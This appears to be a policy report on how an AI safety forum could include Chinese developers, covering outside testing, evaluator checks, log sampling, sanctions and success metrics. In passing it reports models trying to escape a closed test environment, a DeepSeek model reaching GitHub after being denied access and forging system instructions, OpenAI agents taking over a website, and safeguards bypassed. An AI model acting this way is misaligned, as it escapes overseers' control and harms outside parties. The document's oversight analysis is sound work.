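Alibaba published the clearest Chinese example in late September 2026. Its AI division tested whether models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu would try to leave a closed test environment to look for answers. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try and that Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 also made attempts. Alibaba did not measure whether the attempts succeeded. Alibaba has a conflict of interest in testing its competitors, but the result is easier to believe because it ranked a Chinese rival's model worst and disclosed the same problem in its own.

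Chinese government testers are in a weaker position than their British and American counterparts. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that China has no single specialised body like CAISI, and that several ministries and agencies share oversight of AI. Chinese testers also cannot download GPT-6 Astra, whereas CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers.

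CAISI also tested the capabilities of American models with their service-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot arrange. If a forum relies on whatever outsiders can test, Chinese members will face much closer inspection than American ones. For the arrangement to be fair, American members would have to give a Chinese or neutral tester similar access.

### What outside testing cannot show

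A downloaded model reveals little about how its developer behaves. In August, Zhipu said that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Outsiders could see the delay but had no earlier version to compare with the one Zhipu released. In September, according to The Straits Times, Anthropic reported that fairly simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards. That makes the delay look less useful, but it doesn't show what safety work Zhipu did during it.

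Training incidents are hidden in the same way. Colville read Chinese developers' technical papers from 2026 and found that the developers disclose more than their critics might expect. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early training. DeepSeek described a model that reached the code-sharing site GitHub after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. The papers contain no reports of an escape from a properly secured environment or of harm to an outside company. But developers choose what to include, and Colville found that MiniMax did not say whether its agents had ever tried to escape.

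| Outsiders cannot see | What a member could disclose | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Whether the model passed agreed danger thresholds, before release | An evaluator working inside the company |
| Internal use | How many agents work inside the company, what they can reach, and how much of their work staff monitor | The same evaluator, from activity logs |
| Training incidents | A report on the forum's form, with the number of runs | An evaluator who reads a random sample of logs |
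| Security of weights | Who can copy the weights, any known theft, and whether the company passed a simulated break-in | A security auditor from a third country, who reports only a pass or fail |
| Closed Chinese models | Access to the service, with its safeguards switched off for the test | Two national bodies testing in parallel |

The last row matters more now because a forum cannot assume that the next leading Chinese model will be available to download. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* reported in July that Alibaba had kept Qwen 3.7 closed and then announced that Qwen 3.8 would be open. Alibaba has since closed its largest Qwen 4 model.

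### Who could confirm a member's claims

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with access to its staff, logs and unreleased models. This arrangement would reveal more than any other in the table, but it would also be the hardest to set up between China and the United States. An American evaluator at DeepSeek could immediately run into Chinese secrecy law, and much of what a Chinese evaluator would see at OpenAI would require export licences.

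The practical way to check a company's claims is to have a domestic evaluator answer a fixed list of questions written by the forum, such as whether the company ran the agreed tests before release and whether anyone recorded an agent reaching an outside system. The evaluator would answer yes, no or "not permitted to say". Other members would still have to trust the evaluator, but a false answer would require both the company and the evaluator to lie, rather than the company alone.

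Random checks make lying riskier. Suppose a developer runs 50 large tests in three months and hides incidents in five of them. An evaluator who picks ten tests at random and reads the logs has a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five. Reading 20 raises the chance to 93%. If the developer hid only one incident, ten checks would have a 20% chance of finding it. Random checks are therefore more likely to catch repeated concealment than a single lapse. The evaluator also needs a complete list of tests, which it could compare with records of how much computing power the company used.

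An institute in a third country, such as Singapore, would be well suited to testing closed models. It could put the same questions to a Chinese and an American model over the internet, without either government handling the other country's technology. Money and staff would limit how much it could do. Lee and Hedlin put the British institute's annual budget at almost $90 million and the American centre's at $15 million, and a smaller institute may have less.

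Paired testing by two national bodies has a working example in the assessment of Kimi K3, though Britain and the United States are allies. A Chinese and an American body could do it as follows:

1. They agree on a test, a pass mark and a date for publication.
2. Each body tests the same two models, one from each country, with equal access.
3. Each seals its results before it sees the other's.
4. If the results differ by more than the agreed margin, both repeat the test in front of an observer from a third country.
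5. They publish whether each model passed.

Step 3 can use a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character changes the code, so each body can send the other the hash first and the results later. For open weights, an evaluator can also record the hash of the model it tested before release, and anyone who downloads the published version can check that its hash matches.

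The two governments may be moving towards the first step. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Exchanging practices doesn't commit either side to letting the other test anything, so a first paired test should use a harmless subject, such as whether a model reports that it failed a task.

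### How breaches would come to light

Incidents that a member fails to report usually come to light because the victim discloses them first. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems before OpenAI published its own account. American federal law does not require developers to report safety incidents, even to the government. Victim disclosure is less reliable in China, where companies, including victims, must report serious cyber incidents to the authorities but not to the public. A year without public reports of incidents at a Chinese member is therefore weak evidence that it had none, and the forum should rely more on sampled logs.

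Sometimes a public channel for information closes. Zhipu kept a public list of flaws that GLM-5.3 had found in software, then took it down and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Colville reads this as a sign that such channels depend on the government. A forum would have reason to ask Zhipu what it can still report, well before anyone accuses it of a breach.

Selective disclosure is harder to spot because every sentence in a report can be true. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks broke no rule, but it made V4 Pro look better than CAISI's tests did. A forum can prevent this by setting the list of tests in advance and requiring members to report a result for each test or state that they didn't run it.

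The forum can mark its confidential documents to catch members who use them to compete. Each member receives a copy with slightly different wording, so a leaked passage identifies the copy it came from. Test questions can include a unique string of characters, and a model that can complete the string has probably trained on the questions. Neither method proves intent, since an engineer may have copied a file carelessly. Other signs, such as a sales presentation that cites a competitor's confidential incident, are stronger evidence of intent.

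A government may also order a member to leave. The first signs would probably be cancelled trips and unanswered messages, which the company might not be free to explain. The order could come from the US or China, since Washington could put Moonshot on the Entity List as easily as Beijing could call the company's engineers home.

Obeying such an order should not count as a breach. The forum should pause the company's membership without blame, close its access to confidential files and hold it to its existing confidentiality promises. The forum should keep one contact open for urgent warnings if the law allows, and let the company return without reapplying if the order lapses within two years.

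### From a query to expulsion

Most problems should end with a question and an answer. The time limits below are suggestions.

| Response | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Query | A report is late or incomplete, or conflicts with other evidence | The forum's staff ask the member privately, and it answers within five working days |
| Correction | The answer is inadequate, or the member admits a breach | The member files the missing report and explains the cause within 30 days; all members see both |
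| Restriction | A second breach within a year, or a failed correction | The member loses confidential papers on that subject for three months but must keep reporting |
| Suspension | Deliberate concealment, or competitive use of confidential material | The member loses its vote and all confidential papers for at least six months |
| Expulsion | Another deliberate breach, or refusal to cooperate with a review | Membership ends, the forum publishes its reasons, and the company may reapply after two years |

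A suspended or expelled developer should still hear about a serious flaw in its own system, because its customers would suffer if it didn't.

Queries work best when they are routine. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact between the US and Chinese governments before an emergency. Members could similarly hold a monthly call where everyone expects a few awkward questions.

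Competitors should not judge one another, so the forum could appoint five outside reviewers: one American, one Chinese and three from other countries. A restriction or suspension would require three votes, and an expulsion four. Neither the American nor the Chinese reviewer could then expel a company or block its expulsion alone. The accuser would show its evidence to the reviewers, and the accused company would see enough of it to reply.

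### American members under the same rules

American developers would have faced several of these responses in 2026. OpenAI, for example, said nothing publicly for weeks about its agents' takeover of a German website. The reporting scale proposed earlier allows three working days to tell all members. If OpenAI had also told no other developer during those weeks, the response would have moved straight from a query to a correction, and after a second case within the year OpenAI would have lost access to some confidential papers.

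The Hugging Face attack is less clear. The victim disclosed it first, but OpenAI could not have reported its agents' role before it knew about it. The reporting deadline should therefore start when staff have good reason to suspect their own system. A company could then avoid the deadline by not monitoring its systems, so the forum should also treat poor monitoring as a fault that needs correction.

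The reviewers would also have to ask Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot when each company found out about the incidents it reported months after they happened. If Anthropic and Moonshot had each known for two months before reporting, both should get the same response, although members may find it much easier to forgive the company they know.

### Signs after a year

The forum should record its American members' performance for several months before any Chinese developer joins. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a problem came with the new members or was already there. The thresholds are suggestions.

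| Measure | Inclusion is working | Inclusion is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports that arrive on time | At least 90%, for American and Chinese members alike | Below 70% for Chinese members while American members stay above 90% |
| Incidents that outsiders reveal before the member reports them | Fewer than one in ten | More than one in three |
| Typical time to answer a warning | Two working days | More than ten working days |
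| Chinese members' frontier releases with test results supplied beforehand | At least three-quarters | Fewer than a quarter |
| Chinese members' reports that lead another member to change something | At least one in five | None |
| Original members' reports per 1,000 test runs | Within 10% of the earlier level | Down by a third or more |
| Confirmed competitive use of shared material | None | Any deliberate case |

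The sixth measure tests whether members speak less freely when Chinese developers are present. A steep fall in this measure would be a strong reason to move sensitive subjects into smaller groups. If late reports rise among both American and Chinese members, the deadlines or the form are the more likely cause.

A rise in reports can mean more accidents or more honesty, so the number of reports alone is not very informative. Biologists estimate wildlife populations by marking animals and counting how many they catch again, and the same method can give a rough estimate of how many incidents go unreported. If members report 45 incidents in a year, and journalists, victims and researchers independently find 12, of which members had already reported nine, then members apparently report about three-quarters of incidents. The true total is therefore around 45 ÷ 0.75 = 60, and about 15 went unreported.

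Outsiders mostly notice large incidents, and they find fewer in China, but the estimate assumes they are equally likely to find any incident. The forum should therefore make separate estimates for Chinese members and use sampled logs as the second count. The numbers will also be small in the first year. If three Chinese members file eight reports in total, one late report brings their on-time rate below 90%, and the reviewers would learn more from reading that report than from the percentage.
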